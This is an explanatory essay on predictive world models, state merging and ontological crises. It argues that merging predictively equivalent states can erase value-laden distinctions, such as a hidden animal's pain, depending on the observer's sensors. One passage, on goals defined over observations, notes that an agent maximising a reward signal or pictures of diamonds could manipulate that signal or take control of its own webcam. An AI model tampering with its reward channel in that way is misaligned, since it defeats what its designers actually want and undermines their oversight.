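# How the distinctions a predictive world model erases depend on whose sensors define it

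## World models, utility functions and predictive equivalence

A world model describes the states some part of the world can be in, how those states change, and what each state causes an agent to observe. People, robots and AI systems plan with such models, which the AI literature often calls ontologies. Most models contain more detail than their forecasts need, so a designer can shrink them by merging states that no future observation would distinguish. Merged states can still differ in how good they are. The differences that merging removes depend on what the observer can sense and do, and an AI may have sensors that people lack.

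### The sealed box

In a thought experiment, an animal is in a sealed box with a lamp on the outside. People can see the lamp and switch it on or off with a button, but they cannot sense the animal, which is either comfortable or in pain. The animal's condition has no effect on the lamp, which responds only to the button. The people still care about both, and value a lit lamp at 1 and an animal in pain at minus 10.

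| Lamp | Animal | What people see | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | comfortable | lit | 1 |
| on | in pain | lit | −9 |
| off | comfortable | dark | 0 |
| off | in pain | dark | −10 |

The four states, together with the rules for how they change and what they look like from outside, make up a world model. The last column is a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is. An observer here is an agent described by what it can sense and what actions or experiments it can perform. The people outside the box can sense one lamp and press one button.

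Suppose the lamp is on, and the people want to forecast what they will see after one press, or after two, or after leaving the button alone for an hour. The answer is the same whether the animal is comfortable or in pain. The two lamp-on states are therefore predictively equivalent for these people, meaning that both give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the people do. In symbols, states s and s′ are equivalent when

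P(o₁…oₙ | s, a₁…aₙ) = P(o₁…oₙ | s′, a₁…aₙ)

for every sequence of actions a and every sequence of observations o. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this relation under the name trace equivalence.

Merging all equivalent states gives the predictive quotient, which here has two states, lit and dark. It predicts the lamp as well as the original model does, with half as many states, but it merges a state worth 1 with a state worth −9. The difference between comfort and pain is now an erased distinction, and it is value-laden because the merged states differ in utility. If the original model had also recorded which way the animal was facing, the quotient would have erased that too, but this distinction would not be value-laden because the direction doesn't affect utility.

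One grouping of states is finer than another if it splits some of the other's groups and merges none of them; the other is then coarser. Keeping all four states apart is finer than sorting them by lamp, which is finer than putting them all in one group. Sorting by the animal's condition is neither finer nor coarser than sorting by lamp, since each splits the other's groups. The predictive quotient is the coarsest grouping that leaves every forecast unchanged.

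Computer scientists have long had procedures for this kind of reduction. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapted older methods for shrinking automata into an algorithm that starts from any grouping of states and finds the coarsest refinement that respects the dynamics. For a predictive model, the natural starting point is to group states by what the observer sees at that moment. The algorithm then splits any group whose members, under some action, have different probabilities of moving to some group, and repeats until no such group remains. In the sealed box, it starts with two groups, lit and dark, and stops at once because the button has the same effect on the lamp in both members of each group.

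This procedure actually computes a slightly more demanding relation called bisimulation, which compares states step by step as well as by their overall forecasts. Two states can have the same forecasts without being bisimilar. Suppose one state always leads to a stage where a coin toss decides whether the observer sees heads or tails, while another leads with equal chance to a stage that always shows heads or a stage that always shows tails. In both cases the display then goes blank. The two starting states have the same forecasts, but bisimulation separates them because their intermediate stages differ. In the sealed box, both relations give the same two groups.

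A larger difference is that the usual definition of bisimulation in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by pursuing a numerical reward, also requires equivalent states to yield the same immediate reward under every action (*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, 2026). If the reward were the utility column of the table, all four states would have different rewards, so none would merge. That would protect the animal, but only because someone had already included its pain in the reward. A purely predictive quotient does not require equal rewards, so it can distinguish states by the animal's pain only if something the observer senses depends on that pain.

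### Why anyone would put goals into a minimal model

Erasing distinctions is appealing partly because it makes a world model simpler. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) consider how to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. A simulation for a simple robot could in principle include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but almost none of that detail would affect what the robot senses. They propose leaving out whatever the agent cannot distinguish, which is sensible for a test environment.

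When an agent changes its world model, its utility function may no longer apply. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that models the world with classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function refers to states of the old model, so the agent cannot evaluate states of the new one until it or someone else translates the function. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

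The tutorial *Ontology identification* considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A programmer might find the part of an AI's learned model that represents carbon by showing its webcam some graphite and some diamond and checking which parts become active. If the AI then revises its internal representation to save computation, the programmer no longer knows which part represents carbon. According to the tutorial, this kind of problem is likely to arise well before an AI discovers anything new about matter.

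An agent could avoid the problem if its goals referred only to its observations, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way, trying to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about changes in its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. In the diamond case, an agent built to maximise pictures of diamonds could take control of its own webcam. For the people outside the sealed box, a goal stated purely in terms of observations would only be about a lamp.

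So the goal has to be defined on the states of a model, but people can model the same system with different states. One engineer might give the lamp two states, while another might give it two hundred with arbitrary names, most of them redundant copies. Both models would make the same predictions. A utility function defined on either could depend on accidents of the description, for instance by giving two redundant copies different values.

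A minimal predictive model seems to avoid this arbitrariness. Rosas and colleagues show that every world model whose state an agent can work out from its past actions and observations reduces to a single canonical model, called an ε-transducer. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same object as the canonical model of an environment, for a fixed set of possible actions and observations. Relabelling a world model's states or adding duplicates doesn't change the canonical model it reduces to. The canonical model could therefore be used to translate between an old world model and a new one, by reducing both and matching the states that reduce to the same canonical state.

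*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (Baltieri et al., 2025) makes the matching step mathematically precise by comparing an environment with a brain's model of it. Under the paper's general definition, states in two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they map to the same element of a shared object, whose elements represent the possible observable behaviours. The paper uses a version of this idea to explain how a model much simpler than the world can still be good enough for prediction. The comparison requires both systems to have the same actions and observations.

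A utility function U carries over to the quotient exactly when U(s) = U(s′) for every pair of equivalent states s and s′. This condition fails in the sealed box, where the lit state of the small model stands for one state worth 1 and another worth −9, so no single utility is correct for both.

Averaging utility over the states the model merges doesn't solve the problem. If the animal is in pain with probability p whether or not the lamp is lit, then lit is worth 1 − 10p and dark is worth −10p. The difference is 1 for every value of p, so an agent planning with this model will turn the lamp on and ignore the box. If a second button switches the lamp in the same way but also gives the animal a painful shock, the two buttons are interchangeable in the two-state model. The agent could press either one, even though its original utility function penalized pain ten times as much as it rewarded light.

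Well-known advice about changing ontologies does not help here. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that when a valued thing X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. In its example, a species that values warmth and discovers that heat is disordered kinetic energy should go on valuing heat under its new description. That seems right as a default, but it presupposes that the new model contains a Y. A person who learns that pain is a pattern of nerve activity can transfer the old concern to that pattern, but the lamp model contains no nerves and no animal to transfer it to.

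The advice is also less definite when the new model draws more distinctions than the old one. Arbital gives the example of people who valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one thing, then learned that the two are physically different. They might keep valuing both, or change their minds about one. *Ontology identification* gives a similar example with carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts towards the diamond total depends on what the agent's goal really was. The extra detail forces the agent to choose, but the agent can at least represent the options.

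### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc tried to turn translation into a calculation. He works with finite models in which the agent sends a motor symbol (its action), the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol (its observation). For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The programmer has defined a utility function U on the old model, O₀, and the new model is O₁.

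The method looks for a map φ from the new model back to the old. It is a stochastic map, so it may send a new state to a probability distribution over old states instead of to a single one. The agent then values a new state by the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are the same up to relabelling, φ should be exactly that relabelling, and if they are nearly the same, φ should be close to a relabelling. To achieve this, he introduces a second map from the old model to the new, written φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse of φ.

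The maps are good to the extent that each model can simulate the other. Start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old one with φ, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor data after translation. De Blanc measures disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when they match. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

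Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the divergences column by column. Utility appears nowhere in this expression. The search for φ uses only dynamics and sensor data, and the goal goes along with whatever map comes out.

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and can step left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search from random starting points and found several local optima. The best of ten runs mapped the ends to the old ends, the second cell to the old second and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, and φ divides it almost evenly, with probability 0.503 on the old second cell and 0.496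 on the old third.

With this map, the right end has utility 1 and every other cell has utility 0, as intuition suggests. The middle cell is split between two old cells, but this does no harm because both had utility 0. The split would matter if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old third cell. The agent would then assign a utility of 1 to the fourth cell and 0.496 to the middle cell, even though the original goal gave no cell partial value.

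De Blanc also notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is a fair description for the ends of the corridor but overstated for the middle. By his figures, the middle cell of the five maps back to itself with probability 0.276, which is lower than the probability for each adjacent cell.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "highly premature". Another asked why he had used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, though the full expression keeps its value when the two models and their maps swap roles. The first doubt is more serious,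 because nothing in the method shows that the map that best preserves predictions also best preserves what the programmer wanted.

The corridor example does not show that problem. The agent can see directly whether it has reached its goal, and although the middle cells look identical at any one moment, it can tell them apart by walking to an end and counting its steps. Both corridor models are therefore already minimal, so merging equivalent states would erase nothing in either.

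In the sealed-box example, suppose an agent moves from the four-state model to the two-state lamp model and looks for a φ that predicts the lamp correctly. This φ must map lit to some mixture of the two lamp-on states, but the sensor data don't constrain the proportions. An even mixture gives lit a utility of −4 and dark a utility of −5. The translation produces a complete utility function and reproduces every forecast of the lamp, but the agent is now indifferent between the button that shocks the animal and the one that does not.

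De Blanc's method cannot solve this by giving the agent a better sensor, such as a probe that shows whether the animal is in pain. He assumes that the motor and sensor alphabets, the sets of symbols an agent can send and receive, are fixed properties of its body, and he writes that "we will not consider models with different alphabets". The people outside the box have two sensor symbols, lit and dark. An AI that also has the probe has four, one for each combination of lamp state and animal state. The columns of its matrix A would have four entries where the people's have two, so the divergence between them would be undefined. The first extension De Blanc suggests for future work is to decide what should happen when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced.

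## How the erased distinctions depend on sensors and experiments

De Blanc's translation holds the sensor and motor symbols fixed, so it cannot be used to compare an agent that has a probe with one that lacks it. Predictive quotients allow the comparison because every observer's quotient is a grouping of the same underlying states, so one can be finer than another even if the observers use different symbols.

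Defining equivalence by sequences of actions assumes that an observer settles its actions in advance. Real observers react to what they see. They follow a policy, a rule that gives the next action, or the odds of each possible action, after any history of actions and observations. For an observer with given actions and observations, states s and s′ are equivalent when

P^π(o₁…oₙ | s) = P^π(o₁…oₙ | s′)

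for every policy π and every sequence of observations. This condition merges the same pairs as the earlier one. The probability of a history under π is the product of two factors: the probability that π chooses those actions after those observations, and the probability of those observations given those actions. The first factor doesn't involve the state, so if the second is the same for s and s′, the product is too. In the other direction, a fixed list of actions is itself a policy.

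A utility function survives merging only if it is constant on each class, so more utility functions survive when the classes are finer. We therefore need to know what makes an observer's classes finer.

### Better sensors and more actions

Suppose an AI meets two conditions. First, some function f turns each AI observation into the observation people would have had. Second, for every action people can take, the AI has an action with the same effect. Then the AI's quotient is at least as fine as theirs.

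To prove this, take two states s and s′ that are equivalent for the AI, and any policy π that people might follow. The AI can imitate π by applying f to each of its observations and doing what π prescribes after the resulting history. This imitation is one of the AI's policies, so it gives the same distribution over the AI's observation sequences from s as from s′. Applying f to every observation in those sequences gives the distribution of what people would see, so that distribution is also the same from both states. Since π could be any human policy, s and s′ are equivalent for people. Every class of the AI's quotient therefore lies inside a single class of the human one.

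In the sealed box, people can distinguish two classes of states, lit and dark. The AI with the probe has four classes, each containing one state, because each state gives a different pair of readings. The utility function can therefore still be defined on the AI's classes. The AI's quotient can still erase details such as the direction the animal is facing, if neither the lamp nor the probe ever depends on them. At the other extreme, an observer can read the label of every state. Castro and Panangaden point out that such an observer treats two identical copies of a system as different only because their states are labeled differently.

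Both conditions in the proof are necessary. Suppose an animal in pain squeals when someone shakes its box but is otherwise silent, and people can shake the box. People would then separate comfort from pain, but an AI with a better microphone, no probe and no way to shake the box would merge them.

Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves related results for observers with limited memory, although his quotient merges histories of observations instead of world states. His experiments are small controllers that read observations and choose actions. Removing controllers from the family never makes the quotient finer. Nixon also shows that if the family is rich enough, two models that look the same to an observer still look the same after their observations pass through a further noisy channel. This corresponds to letting f in the proof above be random.

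One of Nixon's examples has two actions, A and B, and controllers with no memory. A controller that always chooses A gets the same results after two different histories, and so does one that always chooses B. A controller that chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step has a 1/4 probability of eventually seeing X after one history and Y after the other. These symbols appear only when it has used both actions. All three controllers have the same sensors, but only the randomising one can perform the experiment that distinguishes the histories.

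Extra sensors can also improve decisions. Castro (2011), in *On Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows that giving an agent more sensor readings to act on never lowers the best score it can achieve, if the scoring rule stays the same. With fewer sensors, the agent's belief after a reading is a weighted average of the beliefs it could have reached with the full set, so it has to choose one action for cases it could otherwise have treated separately.

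### Distinctions that are only hard to detect

The distinction between the animal being comfortable and being in pain is erased because nothing the people outside the sealed box will ever see depends on it. Being unable to see the animal would not be enough to erase it. Suppose a fault makes the lamp flicker, so that in any minute it is lit with probability 0.50 if the animal is comfortable and 0.51 if it is in pain. People learn almost nothing about the animal from a single glance, but the two conditions now give different probabilities for future observations, so the exact quotient keeps them separate.

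Learning which condition holds would take patience. Assume that the animal's condition doesn't change and that the minutes are independent. For a test with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, the number of minutes needed is about

n ≈ (1.645 × 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5)² / (0.51 − 0.50)² ≈ 27,000

Here 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5 percent of a normal distribution, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of one minute's reading. People would need to watch for almost 19 days. If pain raised the probability only to 0.501, they would need about 2.7 million minutes, or more than five years. If the pain lasted just one hour, the best possible guess from that hour's readings would be right about 53 percent of the time.

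The exact quotient treats all these cases alike, because any influence above zero preserves the distinction. It therefore overstates what people can know in practice. Merging states that an observer cannot tell apart with a limited amount of data doesn't solve this, because it doesn't produce well-defined classes.

Suppose three levels of pain light the lamp with probabilities 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56. With one day (1,440 minutes) of watching, the same test can separate two rates only if they differ by at least about 0.043. People then cannot tell the middle level from either of the others, but they can tell the lowest from the highest. Being indistinguishable on limited data is therefore not transitive. Any grouping that merges both pairs that people confuse must put all three levels in one class, which also merges the lowest and the highest.

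Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, describe a chain of states in which neighbours differ by 1/n in their probability of moving to a marked state. When n is large, neighbours are nearly identical, yet the first state never moves to the marked state and the last always does. If s matches t within one tolerance and t matches u within another, s is guaranteed to match u only within the sum of the two. In their three-state example, sorting approximate matches into classes can put the middle state with either neighbour, so there is no unique coarsest grouping. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

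*ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) defines the distance between two states as the smallest tolerance at which they are approximately equivalent. This distance is a pseudometric, so it obeys the triangle inequality, though two different states can be at distance zero. Merging states at distance zero loses no predictive accuracy, but before merging other states, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

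A small distance between states can lead to large differences over time. In the setting of Spork and colleagues, two states that match within ε at every step can differ by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ in the probability that some event occurs within k steps, and some systems reach this bound exactly. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the bound is about 0.63.

Nixon derives a similar bound for the value of a policy. If an observer merges histories whose forecasts differ by at most ε, the error in a policy's value over T steps is at most L × T × ε, where L measures how quickly reward can change as forecasts change. The bound is useful if reward depends on what the observer senses, but useless for Tiger, a standard test problem in which an agent must choose between two doors and loses 100 points if it opens the one with a tiger behind it. Tiger's reward depends on a hidden fact, so L can be as large as 110,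 the whole range of rewards.

The sealed box is worse than Tiger because no finite L is large enough. Comfort and pain have identical lamp forecasts but differ by 10 in utility. In the flickering version, the forecasts for one minute differ by 0.01, so L would have to be at least 1,000.

### A hidden variable in a linear system

In a linear system, the difference between a weak influence and none at all comes down to one number. Let x₁ be the lamp's brightness and x₂ the animal's level of pain. People read only x₁, and every minute the variables change as follows:

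x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ + c·x₂

x₂ becomes 0.8x₂

The number c is the strength of pain's effect on brightness. The current reading is x₁ and the next is 0.9x₁ + c·x₂. Control engineers put the coefficients of these readings in an observability matrix, whose rows here are (1, 0) and (0.9, c). Two starting states give the same readings forever exactly when this matrix times their difference is zero. Two rows are enough for two variables, because the coefficients of every later reading are a linear combination of the first two rows.

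If c is 0, the second column of the matrix is all zeros. Any two states with the same brightness then give the same readings, however much they differ in pain, and the quotient erases x₂ completely. If c is 0.1, the matrix has determinant 0.1 and can be inverted. From two successive readings y₀ and y₁, people can calculate the pain as

x₂ = (y₁ − 0.9y₀) / c

Readings of 1.0 and then 1.1 give a pain level of 2. People never sense x₂ directly, but they recover it from its effect on something they can sense. Measurement errors distort the estimate more as the coupling c weakens. An error of 0.01 in the second reading changes the estimate by 0.1 when c is 0.1, and by 10 when c is 0.001.

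The coupling has to run from the hidden variable to the sensed one. If the lamp warms the box and affects the animal, but the animal does not affect the lamp, the second row is still (0.9, 0) and x₂ is lost. The shock button in the original box has the same one-way structure, because people can affect the animal's pain without receiving any evidence of it.

A utility function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is well defined on the quotient exactly when (w₁, w₂) is a linear combination of the matrix's rows. The goal x₁ − 10x₂ meets this condition for any nonzero c, however small, but not when c is 0.

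In a linear system, adding a known amount to the brightness shifts every possible trajectory by a known amount, so people learn nothing from the intervention that they couldn't have learned by watching. In most other systems, what an observer can distinguish also depends on which experiments it can perform.

### Kosoy's rewards and the experiments that measure them

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) asks how an agent could learn to pursue something it does not perceive directly. Her first example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity. Alice may never see the person she helps, but someone could in principle check. Kosoy wants to allow such goals but exclude those that no evidence could ever bear on.

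She illustrates the second kind with a world that has one possible observation and two actions. One action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and can never find out, because it always observes the same thing. An agent that knew the answer could earn 1 on every round after the start, while one that considers both possibilities equally likely expects 1/2 whatever it does. Kosoy compares this to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition have no observable effects.

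Her solution is to attach rewards to what she calls instrumental states instead of to a model's labelled states. She fixes a set of actions and a set of observations, then builds these states up one step at a time. There is only one zero-step state, since nothing has happened yet. A one-step state gives the probability of each observation after each action. With two actions and two observations, two numbers between 0 and 1 are enough to specify it, so the possible one-step states form a square. A state with more steps also specifies which shorter instrumental state follows each combination of action and observation. Continuing without end gives a complete description of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do.

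Kosoy proves that two instrumental states are identical if they produce the same distribution over histories under every policy. Each state of an ordinary world model corresponds to one instrumental state, and two model states correspond to the same one exactly when they are predictively equivalent. A reward on instrumental states therefore applies to every world model with the same actions and observations. This avoids de Blanc's translation problem, but only for rewards that assign the same value to predictively equivalent states.

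She also requires the reward to be continuous and affine. Affine means that the reward of a probabilistic mixture of two states is the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities. No experiment could distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between the two states, so any other reward for the mixture would depend on something unobservable.

Her Theorem 1 shows that for every continuous, affine reward, there is an experiment whose expected score, when started in any state, equals that state's reward. The experiment follows a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and its score is a bounded function of the resulting history. Conversely, every such experiment and score define a continuous, affine reward.

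The flickering lamp shows how weak this guarantee can be. Suppose people want a score whose expected value is 0 if the animal is comfortable and −10 if it is in pain. They could watch for one minute and record −500 if the lamp is lit and +500 if it is dark. The average is 0 at the comfort lighting rate of 0.50 and −10 at the pain rate of 0.51, so the score is unbiased, but a single result is almost useless. A 27,000-minute test with 5 percent error rates allows much less extreme scores, about −10.6 when the test indicates pain and +0.6 when it indicates comfort. In the original box, the lamp does not depend on the animal, so no score from any experiment would work.

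An experiment can also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent facing a closed box with levers outside and a shuttered window. The levers control machinery that can bend scrap metal into paperclips. Opening the shutter shows the agent the shape of the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin that shape. The agent can learn how the levers work by checking occasionally, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to keep its paperclips. The reward is still admissible, because the experiment measures the state of the box as the experiment begins.

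For people who can sense only the lamp, Kosoy's definition excludes concern for the animal just as it excludes concern for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Her main reason is that no agent could learn to pursue such a goal reliably, whether or not the goal is worth having. She relaxes the rule when she considers an agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot might have to sacrifice itself to save someone, even though it would never learn whether the person survived. Kosoy notes that allowing unobservable rewards would make sense of this choice, but her guarantees about learning would no longer hold. She suggests that combining this approach with an outside adviser might recover some of them.

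Her construction keeps the sets of actions and observations fixed, so changing either set changes which rewards are admissible. When an AI gains the probe, a reward for the absence of pain becomes admissible, because a single look at the probe measures it. Any reward that was admissible for people remains admissible for the AI, because it can ignore the probe and run the people's experiment. If the probe breaks, the new reward becomes inadmissible again. *Epistemic Memory* (2025) describes a related quotient that splits classes when an agent gains sensing ability and merges them when its sensors degrade.

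A larger observation set doesn't determine how to extend an old goal. The people's reward for a lit lamp carries over to the AI as a reward that ignores pain, but many other rewards agree with it wherever the lamp model applied. Even with fixed sensors, Kosoy leaves open how best to extend a reward from one model to all instrumental states. She considers choosing the extension with the shortest description and sees no reason to expect de Blanc's method to produce an admissible reward.

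### Observers with incomparable sensors

The AI in the sealed box can see everything that people can see. If it had only the probe and could not see the lamp, it would sort the four states by the animal's condition, while people would sort them by lamp, so neither grouping would be finer than the other.

The two observers' groupings can be combined in two useful ways. The common refinement puts two states together only if both observers merge them. The common coarsening is the finest grouping that is coarser than both observers' groupings. It puts two states together if a chain of states connects them, where at least one observer merges each neighboring pair in the chain.

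| Grouping | Classes | Largest utility gap within a class |
|---|---|---|
| People's, by lamp | 2 | 10 |
| AI's, by condition | 2 | 1 |
| Common refinement | 4 | 0 |
| Common coarsening | 1 | 11 |

The common coarsening contains only the distinctions both observers can make, and in this case there are none. If a person and an AI agreed to use only concepts they could each check independently, they could not describe the lamp or the animal. The common refinement preserves the whole utility function, but neither observer can place a state in it without information from the other.

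Even the common refinement can miss distinctions that the observers could make together. Suppose one observer sees a bit X and another sees a bit Y, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one state of the world the bits are always equal, and in the other they are always opposite. Each observer sees a fair coin in both states, so each merges the two states, and so does the common refinement. An observer with pooled sensors reads both bits. It sees 00 or 11 in the first state and 01 or 10 in the second, so it can tell the states apart after one pair of readings.

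The two observers therefore have to share their raw readings. If each reported only which class of its own quotient the world was in, neither report would differ between the two states, so they would never discover the difference. The animal might be in pain exactly when the bits disagree, and someone could find evidence of the pain only by comparing the two observers' records reading by reading.

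The monotonicity proof implies that the quotient for pooled sensors is at least as fine as each observer's own, provided the combined observer can also do whatever each of them can. It is therefore at least as fine as their common refinement, and the two-bit example shows that it can be strictly finer. In an example from Castro, two sensors produce four joint readings from one state, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, but only two from another state, each with probability 1/2. Either sensor alone reports its signal half the time in both states, so only the joint readings distinguish the states.

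Observers in the same world can also change what the others see. If an AI with better sensors reads the probe and switches the lamp on only when the animal is in pain, the lamp becomes evidence about pain. The people's two-state model was built for a lamp that only they controlled, so its forecasts fail once the AI controls the lamp too.

Castro describes a more abstract version of this problem, in which an agent acts on one set of readings while its model predicts another. In his example, two starting states have the same forecasts for every fixed list of actions. But an agent that reacts to the readings left out of those forecasts can earn a reward on every step after the first from one state, and only 60 percent as much on average from the other. The proof that fixed lists of actions are enough fails here because the agent's choices depend on readings that the forecasts omit. Castro concludes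 that in most situations the predicted readings should include every reading the agent acts on.

### Adding the goal to what the model must predict

If predicting observations isn't enough to preserve what people value, a designer could require the model to predict reward as well. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats reward as another observable on which equivalent states must match. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) applies the same idea to histories and notes that the coarsest such grouping keeps exactly what an agent needs to predict reward and make decisions. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) shows that causal states, which group past observations, can meet the same requirement.

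In the sealed box, using the utility column as the reward keeps all four states apart, even in a model built for people who see only the lamp. The method can also discard more distinctions than a purely predictive quotient does. If only pain mattered and nobody needed to forecast the lamp, two classes would be enough, one for comfort and one for pain.

Goal-based grouping takes this further by letting the goal define the states. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) starts with an agent's experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. A goal ranks probability distributions over these experiences, and equally ranked distributions form one "telic" state. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of someone choosing a route to the park. If the person only wants to get there, all the routes belong to one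 state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café no longer share a state with the rest.

This is a plausible account of why people notice some differences and ignore others, but it cannot help the animal. Goals in this framework rank distributions over what the agent observes and does. The animal's comfort and pain give the people outside the box the same distribution whatever policy they follow, so no goal can rank comfort above pain or pain above comfort. Because telic states group experiences, they can merge ones that an observer can distinguish, but they cannot separate conditions that never affect the observer's experience. Adding a state-based reward to the model can separate those conditions, because the reward may depend directly on the hidden condition.

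A device could deliver that reward as a signal, but the signal would track the animal's pain only if the device could detect the pain, which would make it a new sensor. A designer could instead write the reward as a function on the original four states, but would then need the detailed model, and a view about which of its distinctions matter, before merging any states. This is reasonable if the aim is to make a known goal easier to pursue. It doesn't help the designer find out which distinctions matter, and if the designer forgets to include pain, the merging removes it as before.

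One way to get the missing values is to infer them from behaviour. Amir and colleagues tried this with rats that sampled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar water. They scored each rat's experience by three features: large rewards over small ones, short delays over long ones, and right-hand choices over left-hand ones. The weights fitted to the rats' behaviour emphasised large rewards and short delays more than the weights fitted to simulated random choices did. The researchers inferred how much each feature mattered, but they had chosen the three features in advance, and all of them described things the rats observed or did.

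A designer who is unsure about the values could keep every distinction that any plausible utility function uses. In the sealed box, suppose one candidate function depends only on the lamp and another only on pain. Preserving both distinctions requires all four states. Adding more candidates can split the classes further but can't merge them. If the designer treats every possible function as a candidate, no two states can merge, and the model stays at its original size.

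## Predictive states built from what an observer has seen

A predictive quotient starts from a given list of hidden states. The people outside the sealed box don't have that list, only a record of what they have seen. They can still build states by grouping together all the records that lead to the same forecast.

### Grouping histories by their forecasts

The flickering lamp has a 0.50 chance of being lit in any minute if the animal is in comfort and a 0.51 chance if it is in pain, and the animal's condition never changes. If people start out thinking the two conditions equally likely and then see the lamp lit in 520 of 1,000 minutes, by Bayes' rule they should think pain about 65 percent likely and expect a lit lamp in the next minute with probability 0.5065. The order of the lit and dark minutes makes no difference, so all records with 520 lit minutes and 480 dark ones give the same forecast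 and belong to one predictive state.

In general, two histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state when

P(future observations | h) = P(future observations | h′)

Much of the literature calls this a causal state. The term comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that measures how much structure a process has by what an observer must remember to predict it. The formula applies to an observer that only watches. If the observer also acts, its histories include its actions, and the two forecasts must agree whatever it does next.

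A predictive state summarizes what an observer has learned, so it may not determine what is in the box. After 520 lit minutes, for example, the animal may still be comfortable. A utility function on hidden states therefore becomes an average on predictive states. In this example, the concern about pain contributes about −6.5 to that average (65 percent of −10). With the original lamp, the average stays at its starting value.

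Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved the main theorem about these states, that they are the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive information. Shalizi and Moore later reviewed it in *What Is a Macrostate?*. The proof compares groupings by their mutual information with the future, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the group reduces uncertainty about what comes next. No grouping can have more of this information than the full history has. If a grouping has just as much, then knowing the group is as good as knowing the history for predicting the future. Any two histories in the same group must therefore give the same forecast, apart from exceptions with total probability zero, so they are in the same predictive state. This means that any other grouping that keeps all the predictive information can only split the predictive states further.

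The number of predictive states varies greatly between processes. Jurgens and Brodu (2024), in *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines*, note that a sequence of coin tosses has one, because no past toss helps to predict the next, while the repeating sequence abab… has two. A process with only a few hidden states can have uncountably many predictive states. They also note that a one-to-one transformation of the observations leaves the predictive states unchanged, and conclude that the states are an intrinsic property of the process. This invariance holds for a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit but not for the loss of a sensor, which maps different observations to the same one.

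Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed measuring a system's complexity by counting the bits of uncertainty about how it reached its present state. The result depended on how the system's states were described, and adding redundant copies of a state could make it arbitrarily large. Crutchfield and Shalizi use predictive states to fix this problem in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*.

One of Crutchfield and Shalizi's examples shows how predictive states can lose information about hidden states. Three hidden states form a loop. At each step the system either stays put and emits a 0 or moves to the next state and emits a 1, each with probability 1/2. The output is a series of fair coin tosses, so all three hidden states share one predictive state. An observer who knew the starting state could work out the current one by counting the 1s. A minimal predictor would discard the count because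 it does not improve any forecast. If the system were an animal that was in pain in only one of the three hidden states, the discarded count would be the only evidence of its pain.

### Subjective observables and objective dynamics

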